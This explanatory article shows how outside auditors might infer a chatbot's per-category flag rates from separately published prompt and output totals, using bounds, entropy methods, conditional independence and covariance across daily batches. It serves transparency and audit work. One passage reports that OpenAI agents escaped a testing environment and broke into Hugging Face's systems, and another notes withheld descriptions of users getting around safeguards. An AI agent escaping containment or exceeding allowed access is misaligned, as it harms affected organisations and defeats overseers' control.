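# Auditing a deployed AI model from separate totals for prompts and outputs

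## What is published about a deployed model, and what is lost when records are not matched?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep records of what users ask and what the models answer. Outsiders rarely see those records, but they may see totals, such as how many prompts concerned medicine or programming and how many outputs a safety filter flagged. If a company publishes totals for prompts and outputs without showing which outputs came from which prompts, the figures are unpaired statistics. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the company who checks how the model behaves, then has to infer how often medical prompts lead to flagged outputs, because the totals don't show this directly.

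Statisticians studied this problem long before chatbots existed. They use the term "ecological inference" for the general task of estimating relations between individual records from group totals. A closely related problem is the "broken sample", a sample of pairs in which the pairing has been lost, leaving only two unordered lists of values.

### A table with the middle missing

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 1,000 prompts in one day. A classifier (a program that assigns labels) finds that 100 of them are about medicine. Another classifier reads the outputs and flags 50, perhaps because they give dosages that company policy rules out. The company can see each prompt next to its output, so it could draw up this table:

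| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompt | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Other prompt | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A record here is one prompt with its output. The right-hand column and bottom row show marginal totals, each of which counts all records with one attribute, regardless of their other attributes. Dividing the four inner cells by 1,000 gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of prompt category and output flag: 2% medical and flagged, 8% medical and unflagged, 3% other and flagged, and 87% other and unflagged. The conditional flag rate is the share of prompts in one category whose outputs were flagged. It is 20/100, or 20%, for medical prompts and 30/900, or 3.33%, for other prompts, so medical prompts are six times as likely to have their outputs flagged.

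Suppose the company publishes only that 10% of prompts were medical and that its filter flagged 5% of outputs. Both percentages are true, but readers can't recover the sixfold difference from them. The company would publish the same two percentages if the filter had flagged 5 of the 100 medical outputs and 45 of the 900 others, which is 5% of each group.

Let p be the share of prompts that are medical, q the share of outputs with a flag, and r the share of records that are both. The conditional flag rates are then

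- r / p for medical prompts,
- (q − r) / (1 − p) for all others.

The public has p = 0.10 and q = 0.05 but lacks r, which is 0.02. Only one number is missing because the rows and columns have to add up to their totals, so anyone who learns one of the four inner cells can work out the other three. With ten prompt categories instead of two, nine numbers would be missing. On their own, p and q constrain r only loosely.

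A company may publish such totals repeatedly. A batch is a set of records, such as one day's conversations, for which both kinds of total are public. M is the number of records in a batch and N is the number of batches, so a year of daily totals from this chatbot would have M = 1,000 and N = 365. Repetition helps because the totals vary by chance. If medical prompts draw more flags than others, days with unusually many medical prompts should also tend to have unusually many flags. In the batch method, an auditor tries to infer r from how the two totals vary together.

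### What companies and regulators put into public view

Full records, with each prompt beside its answer, are public only for special collections such as WildChat, a dataset of conversations between people and AI models. An auditor could compute any conditional rate from WildChat, but the rate would describe a different population of conversations from the one being audited. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that WildChat contains many requests for image-generation prompts, and that LMSYS, another public collection, leans toward users testing what a model can and cannot do.

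Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mostly publishes cross-tabulated figures for its own traffic, meaning counts or shares from inside the table. For an auditor who wants a flag rate, these would be as good as the records themselves, since they contain r. In Clio, a system built by Tamkin and colleagues, Claude labels every conversation in a sample with several attributes, such as topic and language, and the system then groups similar conversations into clusters. Because each conversation's labels stay together, an analyst can color a map of topics by the fraction of refusals in each. A refusal rate per topic is the same kind of quantity as the 20% in the example, so Anthropic can already compute what an outside auditor would want. The general usage results it released, from one million conversations on its Free and Pro plans, were mainly topic shares (web and mobile development made up more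 than 10%) and differences in topic between languages.

Anthropic (2026) went further in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sorted the main output of each conversation into more than 30 kinds and tabulated these against the conversation's purpose. Documents and reports were the main output of 20% of work conversations, 21% of coursework conversations and 6% of personal ones. Of the conversations that produced database queries, 82% were for work. Purpose is roughly a property of the request and kind of output a property of the answer, so this is very nearly the table an auditor needs, except that the auditor's table would show whether the output was flagged instead of what kind it was. Anthropic also reports a correlation of 0.87 between the reading levels of prompts and answers, which nobody could calculate from separate lists of the two.

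Such crossings are possible because Claude answers the same questions about every conversation in the sample, as Anthropic explained when it introduced an earlier edition. One of the resulting measures is whether Claude succeeded at the task, which is close to a flag for failure. The data files of Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) already included a breakdown by task of whether users handed work over to Claude or worked alongside it.

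In these reports the company chose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let outside researchers choose them. The researchers came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Claude answered each group's questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received categories and percentages but no conversations. The Oxford group reported that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, which can only be established from paired records.

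The pilot comes closer than anything else here to an outsider's measurement of flag rates, but it still falls short. Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), redactions and removals affected between 2.96% and 4.28% of conversations in each study. If a filter flags only 5% of outputs, a gap that large in material about circumvented safeguards could badly distort the flag rate. Requiring Claude to name a problem in every conversation would not produce a count of flags either. Anthropic warns that Claude will find one, however small, and the resulting categories will overstate how often things go wrong.

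OpenAI's usage statistics describe users and their prompts. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used language models to label a representative sample of conversations, about 1.1 million according to Harvard's account of the study. OpenAI now updates figures of this type in *Signals individual data* (2026). The October edition covers messages up to September 2026 and cross-tabulates topics with work use, users' self-reported age, and whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. These tables compare one attribute of users or prompts with another, and the page includes no output flags.

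In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, but it graded the model's responses largely on test conversations selected for their difficulty. The prompt and output figures therefore describe different sets of conversations, and an auditor can learn less from them than from unpaired totals for a single batch. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. This provides an output total without a prompt total, and at one figure a year the batches would accumulate slowly. Transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act break moderation decisions down by type of violation, but they mostly concern content that users post on platforms, where there is no prompt to match.

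None of these releases quite matches the example, in which one company publishes prompt categories and output flags for the same conversations, batch after batch. But both kinds of data exist, and Anthropic's continuous daily sampling suggests that a regular series would be feasible.

### Why the link goes missing

Companies probably keep separate totals for prompts and outputs partly for practical reasons. A company may run one classifier on prompts and another on outputs, each with its own log, sampling rate and deletion date. Once either log is deleted, nobody can match the two. Some customers also have agreements under which the company keeps no conversations at all, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded these customers from their analysis, along with business accounts. A company can keep running counts even when it can't keep the conversations. But these limits don't require separate totals,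 because a system that labels both the prompt and the output before deleting a conversation could also count the pairs.

Privacy gives a company a stronger reason to publish only separate totals. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its employees get no access to raw conversations through Clio, and that every insight it shares covers a meaningful diversity of users. Companies usually keep such promises by setting a minimum group size, which mostly affects the inner cells of a table because their counts are smallest. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the threshold in the ChatGPT study's secure environment as 100 users. If the same rule applied to two days of the invented chatbot, with 2,000 conversations from 2,000 different people, the 200 medical prompts and the 100 flagged outputs would pass,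 but the 40 records that are both medical and flagged would not. Withholding only that cell would not hide it, because the 160 unflagged medical records pass the threshold and a reader could subtract them from the 200 medical prompts. To hide the 40, the company has to withhold all four inner cells and publish only the marginal totals.

Anthropic gives an example of this subtraction. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the one conversation left over must be "high". The company does not count such a recovery as a harm unless it exposes a person, a small group or an organization, so it accepts some tables that a stricter publisher would blank out. But it plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will remove more small cells. It made this decision after privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks auditing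 the pilot data. They identified no users, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) disputes that their audit ruled out an attacker who plants conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues concede that providers also face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even where release would serve the public, because competitors could learn about their users from the data. Publishing a flag rate for each category has a further drawback for the company because it shows where the product fails. Anthropic also found its pilot slow and resource-intensive, partly because every dataset had to go through privacy review before outsiders could see it.

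### What outside auditors work with instead

An auditor without usage data can write prompts and examine the outputs. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), for example, audits one vendor's on-device language model with a fixed set of test items, through the interface open to developers. The auditors know which answer belongs to which question, so they can calculate failure rates directly. The rates hold for those items and the model version tested, but the generation logs do not record which version that was. How often real users run into the same failures depends on what they ask. *Say It Another Way* (2025) calls the diversity of real-world prompts a major challenge for auditors, because small changes in wording can change a model's output substantially, and tries to address it by generating paraphrases that resemble how people write.

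In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much more access helps an auditor. In one experiment, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had an auditing program estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. The gap between two conditional flag rates (16.67 percentage points in the running example) has the same form. With a reasonably large auditing program, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while giving the program access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

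For this sort of question, data seem to be more useful than access to the model's internals. But every query in the experiment was paired with its response, so even the lowest level of access that Goyal and colleagues considered gives an auditor more than unpaired totals would. They say a later study could add deployment logs, which they did not test.

In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditing program could detect mismatched records. In half of the cases, a simulated developer reported the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. When the program could see only yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than guessing, however much data it had. The substitute inputs had been chosen to be hard to detect, and the experiment used small classifiers rather than chatbots, but the same problem applies to flags, because a flag alone doesn't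 show which prompt produced it. An auditor who received matched records would still have to trust the company's matching or find another way to verify it.

Companies resist deeper access because it may expose trade secrets and private information. Goyal and colleagues show that access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

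Published totals are attractive because auditors can use them without a visit, a contract or access to the model. However, no published audit of a deployed language model appears to have used the batch method. The case for the method rests on statistical theory and on its use with other kinds of data.

### Independence and pairing leakage

For the theory to hold, the records must be independent. In the running example, each conversation must be a separate draw from the same joint distribution, with a 2% chance of being medical and flagged, an 8% chance of being medical and unflagged, and so on. One conversation must not influence the next. Batches must also be independent, so that a high count on Monday does not make a high count on Tuesday more likely.

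Actual traffic gives reasons to doubt that requests are independent draws from a fixed mix. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts using Claude to generate spam. A few thousand near-identical requests from one source can't be treated as a few thousand independent draws. The mix of requests also changes over time. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

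The release must also be free of pairing leakage, which is any information beyond the batch totals about which output belongs to which prompt. Two lists in the same order reveal every pair, and matching timestamps reveal almost as much. If a company shuffled its prompts and outputs but published the reading level of each, an outsider could use the strong correlation that Anthropic measured to sort both lists and guess many of the pairs better than chance. This extra information would make r easier to estimate, but the estimate would no longer come from the totals alone, and the company would have revealed the links it separated the records to protect.

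## What can two totals say about how prompts and outputs go together?

Suppose an auditor has one day of totals from the invented chatbot (100 medical prompts and 50 flagged outputs among 1,000 records) and no information about which outputs went with which prompts. These totals rule out some flag rates for medical prompts but leave a wide range possible, so the auditor can't get a single figure without adding an assumption.

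### The range of possible flag rates

At most 50 records can be both medical and flagged, because only 50 outputs were flagged. The minimum depends on how many of the flagged outputs could have come from non-medical prompts. There are 900 non-medical prompts, so all 50 could have come from them and the overlap could be zero. If the filter had flagged 950 outputs instead, at most 900 could have come from non-medical prompts, so at least 50 would have come from medical ones.

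With p for the medical share, q for the flagged share and r for the share that is both, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly in the 1930s, though they were already implicit in George Boole's work on logic. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.05, r lies between 0 and 0.05, so the flag rate for medical prompts, r/p, lies between 0 and 50%. The totals alone can't narrow this range, because for any whole number k from 0 to 50, a valid table exists with k medical prompts flagged, 100 − k medical prompts unflagged, 50 − k other prompts flagged and 850 + k other prompts unflagged.

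The flag rate for the 900 other prompts lies between 0 and 5.56%, a much narrower range. A category's flag rate cannot exceed q divided by the category's share of prompts, so the upper limit is low for common categories and high for rare ones. If 2% of prompts were about explosives, a flag total of 5% would allow any rate from 0 to 100% in that category. The limit is therefore least informative for rare categories, which auditors often care about most. It is still useful when flags are rare. If the filter had flagged only 0.5% of outputs, at most 5% of medical prompts could have had flagged outputs, and an auditor could report that without assuming anything about how prompts and outputs were paired.

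In the example, the auditor can't tell whether medical prompts draw more flags than others. The two groups have equal flag rates at k = 5, and the bounds allow k to be lower or higher. More prompts wouldn't narrow the range. With a million prompts, 100,000 of them medical, and 50,000 flagged outputs, the medical flag rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 50%, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which prompts produced the flagged outputs, not from chance. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observable data, together with the assumptions, fixes it uniquely. The medical flag rate is only partially identified, since the totals confine it to a range.

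### Ways to choose a single answer

Frogner and Poggio (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Inference of Joint Distributions from their Marginals*, call the task of recovering a joint distribution from its marginal totals "inherently ill-posed". Any method that returns one answer has to bring in outside information, and different methods give very different answers for the chatbot:

| How the inner cells are filled | Medical and flagged | Flag rate, medical | Flag rate, other |
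|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0 | 0% | 5.56% |
| Independence, or maximum entropy | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| True table | 20 | 20% | 3.33% |
| Minimum entropy (here also the upper Fréchet bound) | 50 | 50% | 0% |

All four rows fit the published totals perfectly, so an auditor can't choose between them by checking the fit.

Independence means that the chance of a flag is the same for every prompt category. Then r = p × q = 0.005, or five records, and the estimated medical flag rate is a quarter of its true value. The bigger problem for an audit is that anyone who assumes independence will conclude that medical prompts are flagged no more often than others, whatever the totals are.

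Maximum entropy is a more principled-sounding way to reach the same answer. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the result of a random draw is. The principle is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the data, on the grounds that it adds the least unsupported information. The entropy of a joint distribution is the sum of its two variables' entropies, minus the information either variable gives about the other. When the totals fix the two individual entropies, the joint entropy is highest if that information is zero, which means the variables are independent.

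Counting the possible pairings gives the same estimate. If someone paired the 1,000 outputs with the 1,000 prompts at random, about five medical prompts would receive a flagged output on average, with a standard deviation of about two. The true table has 20, about seven standard deviations above that average, so hardly any random pairing resembles it. But a chatbot doesn't pair outputs with prompts at random, so the fact that most pairings give about five is no reason to expect five.

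Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026), in *Learning from Totally Unpaired Data via Minimum Conditional Entropy Coupling*, make the opposite choice. They want to predict a class from features using only a broken sample. They assume that a good predictor exists and choose the pairing that leaves the least uncertainty about the class once the features are known. In one example, 55% of phones run operating system A, 95% use 5G, and 52% have a certain bug. These totals allow a pairing in which the bug affects exactly the A phones with 5G, so it can be predicted perfectly. They also allow a pairing in which it affects exactly the A phones with 5G and the B phones with 4G. Prediction is perfect there too, and the totals can't determine which pairing is correct.

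For the chatbot, the lowest entropy must lie at one end of the Fréchet range. Entropy is 0.57 bits at the upper end and 0.75 bits at the lower end, so the method assigns all 50 flags to medical prompts. Its estimate of 50% is two and a half times the true rate.

Li and colleagues acknowledge how much their method depends on their assumption. In tests on five public datasets, it could beat a guess based only on class frequencies when little uncertainty remained about the class (a conditional entropy below about 0.3), but could do worse otherwise. An auditor can't check this condition without paired records, and it can hold even when prompt category is a poor predictor. Flags in the example are so rare that the uncertainty about them is only 0.29 bits before anyone looks at the prompt, and learning whether the prompt is medical reduces it only to 0.26 bits.

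### Adding a variable that both releases share

A company might break down both sets of totals by region or model version. With version, for example, an analyst would have one table of prompt categories by version and another of flags by version. This is the usual setting for statistical matching, a family of methods for combining datasets that share some variables but lack linked records.

The standard assumption in statistical matching is conditional independence. Here, it would mean that among records from the same model version, medical prompts are no more or less likely than others to have flagged outputs. The analyst multiplies the medical share by the flagged share within each version, weights the result by the version's share of records, and adds up:

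r = Σ P(version) × P(medical | version) × P(flagged | version).

Suppose the chatbot's 1,000 records came from two versions, and medical users had mostly stayed on the older one. The public sees every column below except the last:

| | Records | Medical | Flagged | Medical and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 600 | 90 | 15 | 12 |
| Newer version | 400 | 10 | 35 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 20 |

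Assuming conditional independence, the expected number of flagged medical records is 90 × 15 / 600 = 2.25 for the older version and 10 × 35 / 400 = 0.875 for the newer one. That is about 3.1 of the 100 medical records, or 3.1%, which is further from the truth than the 5% an analyst would get by ignoring the versions. The estimate is lower because medical prompts went mainly to the version with fewer flags, and the assumption ignores that both versions were flagged more often on medical prompts than on others.

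The shared variable is more useful without the assumption. In the older version, at most 15 records can be both medical and flagged, because only 15 are flagged. In the newer version, at most 10 can be both, because only 10 are medical. Across the two versions, then, at most 25 records can be both, so the medical flag rate lies between 0 and 25%, a range half as wide as the original.

The ceiling falls because the older version has fewer flagged outputs than medical prompts, while the newer one has more. If both versions had fewer, the ceiling would have stayed at 50%. The floor rises only if medical prompts and flagged outputs are both so common in a group that they must overlap. If 28 of 30 conversations were medical and 15 had flagged outputs, at least 13 would be both. Totals for groups that small nearly reveal the individual pairs of prompts and outputs.

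Conditional independence is hard to defend for a chatbot because outputs depend directly on prompts. An auditor wants to know whether medical prompts lead to more flagged outputs from the same model. Assuming that they don't, once the model version is known, rules out most of what the audit could have found.

### Fairness audits with separate data

The assumption is more reasonable in some audits of automated decisions. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that knows its loan applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. A census supplies a table of occupation by ethnicity, so occupation is the shared variable. Ethnicity is not an input to the bank's model, so applicants with the same savings and occupation have the same chance of a loan. The auditor lacks only the relation between savings and ethnicity within each occupation.

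Ramineni and colleagues work out which joint distributions fit both tables. Three yes-or-no variables give eight unknown cells and six independent equations, which leaves two free numbers. They step each free number through 100 values, keep the combinations that produce a valid table, and calculate fairness measures for each. These measures include the difference between two groups' approval rates and the ratio between those rates, called disparate impact.

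They tried this on 25,000 simulated cases, made from 1,000 random populations with 25 pairs of input tables each. They distorted 24 of every 25 pairs so that the two tables disagreed, as data from different sources often do. The range of feasible values always contained the true value, but the ranges were wide. The range for the difference in approval rates, which can only run from −1 to 1, had an average width of 0.57.

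The average of the feasible values had a mean error of only 0.002 as an estimate of the true difference across all cases, with a spread of 0.151. The mean error is small because overestimates and underestimates cancel out across thousands of random populations, so it doesn't show how close the estimate will be for an auditor's single population. The midpoint of the chatbot's range is 25%, which is close to the true 20% only by coincidence, because it would still be 25% if medical prompts drew no more flags than any others.

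Ramineni and colleagues also tested conditional independence on real datasets, where they could compare the estimate with the full records. For COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in Florida, the estimated disparate impact matched the true ratio to three decimal places. It was off by 0.047 for Adult, a US dataset on income, and by 0.178 for German Credit. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so the German Credit error is large enough to change a verdict. An auditor who has only the separate tables can't tell whether the estimate is accurate or far off.

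Bounds can sometimes settle such a question without the assumption. When Ramineni and colleagues reduced the Adult data to three yes-or-no variables, every feasible ratio was below 0.8, so an auditor could raise a concern without knowing the exact ratio. Their grid search wouldn't scale to many variables, though, since five yes-or-no variables could require 10^36 combinations.

*Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) starts from data that look more like the chatbot's totals. An insurer might publish how many people it classifies as at risk of diabetes in each US state, while the government publishes how many people there have diabetes. Outsiders can't see whether the insurer picked the right people. If having diabetes stands for a medical prompt and the insurer's label stands for the flag, each state has a two-by-two table with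 known row and column totals but unknown cells.

Their simplest example has two regions of equal size. In the left region, 30% of people have the condition and the classifier predicts it for 50%. In the right region, both figures are 70%. If the classifier makes as few mistakes as possible given these totals, it is wrong about 10% of people overall. All of these mistakes are false alarms in the left region, so the classifier treats the two regions differently.

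Suppose instead that the classifier is fair in the sense of equalized odds: people without the condition face the same false alarm rate everywhere, and people with it face the same risk of being missed. The totals then imply a false alarm rate of 35%, a miss rate of 15%, and an overall error rate of 25%. From the totals alone, an outsider can't tell which classifier the company has or how often it is wrong, but can disprove a claim that it is both fair in this sense and wrong about fewer than 25% of people.

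For other cases, Sabato and Yom-Tov calculate the least unfairness consistent with the totals. They define unfairness as the share of people whom a classifier treats differently from a common baseline. These lower bounds can be far below the true unfairness, so they can be poor estimates of it. For one classifier on the Adult data, with men and women as the two groups, the true unfairness was 5.10%, about ten times the lower bound of 0.52%. For a classifier on the COMPAS data, the true unfairness was 10.44% and the lower bound was 3.34%.

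The bounds are loose because two groups give only two equations. A fair classifier has two unknown rates, so some fair classifier will usually fit both equations. Each further group adds an equation that the same two rates must satisfy, which makes fairness easier to rule out. The batch method uses days much as Sabato and Yom-Tov use regions.

### A dataset with plausible totals and wrong combinations

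In April 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million fictional Korean adults with realistic ages, jobs and life stories. NVIDIA states in its documentation that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, without interactions. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the personas with official statistics to see how this kind of simplification affects combinations of traits.

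The totals for age, sex and province matched closely. The average gap in a province's share of the population, for example, was 0.06 percentage points. But many combinations did not match, and anyone who checked only the age and sex totals would have missed this. Women made up 29% of the personas working as plant and machine operators, against about 10% in the official figures, and 40% of managers, against 19%. Korea has conscription, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active military duty, but only about 1% of male personas aged 19 to 25 were.

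The personas also poorly reproduced the relationship between field of study and occupation. In a survey of Korean graduates, 18% of those with engineering, manufacturing or construction degrees worked as plant and machine operators, compared with 4% of personas with those degrees. Some of this gap may arise because the survey covers graduates from several years earlier, but restricting the personas to young university graduates didn't shrink it.

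Some of the totals were wrong too, so the case is an imperfect demonstration. The dataset's share of people with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 percentage points too high, and its share of unmarried people is 9.3 points too low. The result for sex and occupation also depends partly on how Bae sorted 2,120 free-text job titles into official classes. With the main sorting, the association between sex and occupation was 58% as strong as in the official data, which fails Bae's threshold of 70%. With a sorting that Bae reviewed by hand, it was between 71% and 73%, which narrowly passes. Under both sortings, though, women were heavily overrepresented in the most male-dominated jobs.

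### Two worlds with the same record

No method, however clever, can do better than the bounds if the record is the same whether the model is safe or harmful, because the record then gives no way to tell which it is.

Suppose the auditor will object if the medical flag rate exceeds 10%. The rate is 20% in a harmful world and 5% in a safe one, but in both worlds the company reports that 10% of prompts are medical and 5% of outputs are flagged. Any decision rule that uses only these figures must make the same decision in both worlds or, if it involves some randomness, make each decision with the same probability. It therefore can't reliably approve the safe model and object to the harmful one.

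Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, use this argument to put a number on the unavoidable error. Let a be the probability that the auditor's rule abstains. The rule approves or objects with a combined probability of 1 − a. Approving is a mistake in the harmful world, and objecting is a mistake in the safe one. Since both probabilities are the same in the two worlds, the error rate in at least one world must be

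(1 − a) / 2 or more.

If the rule abstains 20% of the time, it is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. If it never abstains, it is wrong at least half the time in one of them, which is no better than tossing a coin. Behera and Payal present this as an application of standard arguments, not a new principle.

The limit applies to the worse of the two worlds. An auditor with good outside evidence that harmful models are rare could approve every model and usually be right. But that auditor would be wrong every time the model was harmful, and would have made the decision without using the published totals.

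To illustrate the argument, Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated updates to AI agents. The two updates in each pair had identical public records over 50 rounds, but one was safe and the other caused harm after deployment. Each of nine decision rules, from fixed thresholds to more elaborate sequential tests, made the same decisions for both updates in every pair. The way the pairs were built guaranteed this result. The experiment shows that the more elaborate rules had no advantage when the record lacked the relevant information, but it doesn't show how often real audits face such pairs. New observations of harm, labeled by group, could separate the safe updates from the harmful ones, much as a small matched sample could for the chatbot.

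The argument requires the public record to have the same probability distribution in both worlds. This holds exactly if the company publishes long-run shares of 10% and 5%, but only approximately if it publishes daily counts, which vary by chance. The two counts tend to rise and fall together in the harmful world but vary independently in the safe one, where every category has a 5% flag rate. One day's counts give very little evidence of this difference, but a long series can show it.

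## How can repeated batches reveal the joint distribution?

In the batch method, the auditor checks whether flags tend to rise on days when, by chance, the chatbot receives more medical prompts. Suppose the flag rates are 20% for medical prompts and 3.33% for the rest. A day with 100 medical prompts among 1,000 should then produce about 20 + 30 = 50 flags. With 110 medical prompts the expected number is 22 + 29.7 = 51.7, and with 90 it is 48.3. The daily number of flags has a standard deviation of about 7, so an increase of 1.7 would not be noticeable on a single day. Over many days, though, the chance variation averages out, and the relationship between medical prompts and flags becomes visible.

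### The covariance of the two totals

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when both tend to be high on the same days and low on the same days.

For record i of the day's M records, let Xᵢ be 1 if the prompt is medical and 0 otherwise, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the output is flagged and 0 otherwise. The published totals are X, the sum of the Xᵢ, and Y, the sum of the Yᵢ. The product XᵢYᵢ is 1 only if the prompt is medical and its output is flagged, so its average is r. The covariance of Xᵢ and Yᵢ is therefore r − pq.

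The covariance of the totals is the sum of the covariances between every prompt and every output. With 1,000 records there are a million such terms. In 999,000 of them the prompt and the output come from different records, and because the records are independent, these terms are all zero. The other 1,000 terms pair a prompt with its own output, and each equals r − pq. So

cov(X, Y) = M(r − pq).

For the chatbot this is 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 15. An auditor doesn't have to know which terms belong to true pairs, because the false pairs contribute nothing on average. Turning the equation around gives the missing number:

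r = cov(X, Y)/M + pq = 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02.

In practice the auditor estimates p, q and the covariance from the published series, then fills in the rest of the table by subtraction.

*A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* (Jacobs, 2025) describes the same situation with a weighted tetrahedron whose faces are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Someone tosses it repeatedly and counts the 1s in each position separately. In the smallest example, there are two tosses, the chance of 11 is 1/8, and the chances of a 1 in the first and second positions are 5/24 and 13/24. The formula gives a covariance of 2 × (1/8 − 5/24 × 13/24) = 7/288. Jacobs also lists the probabilities of all nine possible pairs of totals, and calculating the covariance directly from that list gives the same value.

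*A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* also shows that, for a known number of tosses, the means and the covariance determine the whole distribution. So they identify r, and the covariance distinguishes the previous section's safe world, where it is 0, from the harmful one, where it is 15.

The argument works only if the records are independent and p, q and r are the same in every batch. If usage or the model changes between batches, the totals can move together for other reasons. The number of medical prompts must also vary between batches. If the company selected exactly 100 medical and 900 other conversations for each day's statistics, the covariance would be zero whatever the flag rates were.

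### Correlation and slope

Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations. The variance of the medical total is Mp(1 − p) = 90, and that of the flag total is Mq(1 − q) = 47.5. M appears in the covariance and in both variances, so it cancels:

corr(X, Y) = (r − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)) = 0.015 / 0.0654 = 0.23.

This is also the correlation between the two yes-or-no labels on a single record, which statisticians call the phi coefficient. It would be 0.23 whether each batch held ten conversations or a million, because the shared and unrelated variation grow in the same proportion as batches get larger. Precision therefore depends more on the number of batches than on their size. The correlation is fairly weak. Its square is 0.05, so the number of medical prompts accounts for only about 5% of the variance in daily flags.

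The slope is easier to interpret. If the auditor plots each day's flags against its medical prompts and fits a straight line, the expected slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the medical total, or 15/90 = 0.167. In symbols,

(r − pq) / (p(1 − p)) = r/p − (q − r)/(1 − p),

and the right-hand side is the medical flag rate minus the flag rate for everything else, 20% − 3.33%. The two sides match because a batch has a fixed size. One more medical prompt means one fewer prompt of another kind, so the expected number of flags rises by the difference between the two rates.

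The fitted line also gives the two rates. It predicts 33.3 flags for a day with no medical prompts, which is 3.33% of 1,000, and 200 flags for a day with only medical prompts, which is 20%. The standard deviation of the medical total is 9.5, so nearly all days have between 70 and 130 medical prompts, and the auditor has to assume that the rates would stay the same outside that range. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.05, the difference between the rates has to lie between −5.56 and 50 percentage points, so if the fitted slope is outside these limits, chance or a false assumption has distorted it.

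Real batches also differ in size, and ignoring this can badly distort an auditor's estimate. Busy days bring more medical prompts and more flags even if the two are unrelated. Suppose the chatbot averages 1,000 conversations a day, with a standard deviation of 100. The variation in traffic adds pq × 100² = 50 to the covariance of the raw totals, raising it from 15 to 65. The formula then gives r = 0.07, which is impossible because only 5% of outputs have flags.

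To avoid this, the auditor can compare each day's totals with what its own size would lead one to expect. For a day with n conversations, x medical prompts and y flags, the auditor calculates

(x − np)(y − nq) / n

and averages the results over all days. The average estimates r − pq directly, whatever the sizes of the batches.

### Several categories at once

A company would probably publish more than two prompt categories, and perhaps several output labels. The covariance formula applies to each pairing of a prompt category with an output label. *Discrete multivariate distributions* (Vorobyev and Golovkov, 2008) gives the general version. When several kinds of event can occur in each of n independent trials, the table of covariances between their totals is n times the covariance table for a single trial.

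If p_k is the share of prompts in category k and q_l is the share of outputs with label l, the estimated joint share of the two is

p_k × q_l + cov(X_k, Y_l)/M.

The first part is what independence would predict, and the second corrects it. Suppose the chatbot's other prompts divide into programming (30% of all prompts, with a flag rate of 1%) and everything else (60%, with a flag rate of 4.5%). The calculation for the flagged outputs would be:

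| | Share of prompts | Flagged share if independent | Covariance with flags | Flagged share, corrected | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10% | 0.005 | +15 | 0.020 | 20% |
| Programming | 30% | 0.015 | −12 | 0.003 | 1% |
| Everything else | 60% | 0.030 | −3 | 0.027 | 4.5% |
| Total | 100% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 5% |

The covariance is positive for categories with flag rates above the overall 5% and negative for those below it. The three prompt totals always add up to 1,000, so the covariances add up to zero and the corrected table has the right totals.

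With real data, chance errors can make a cell negative. If the estimated covariances were +15, −16 and +1, the flagged share for programming would be −0.001. Setting it to zero would make the flagged shares add up to 0.051 instead of 0.050, so the auditor can then multiply the other flagged shares by 50/51 and recalculate the unflagged cells by subtraction. With more than two output labels, the auditor would have to rescale rows and columns in turn until both sets of totals match.

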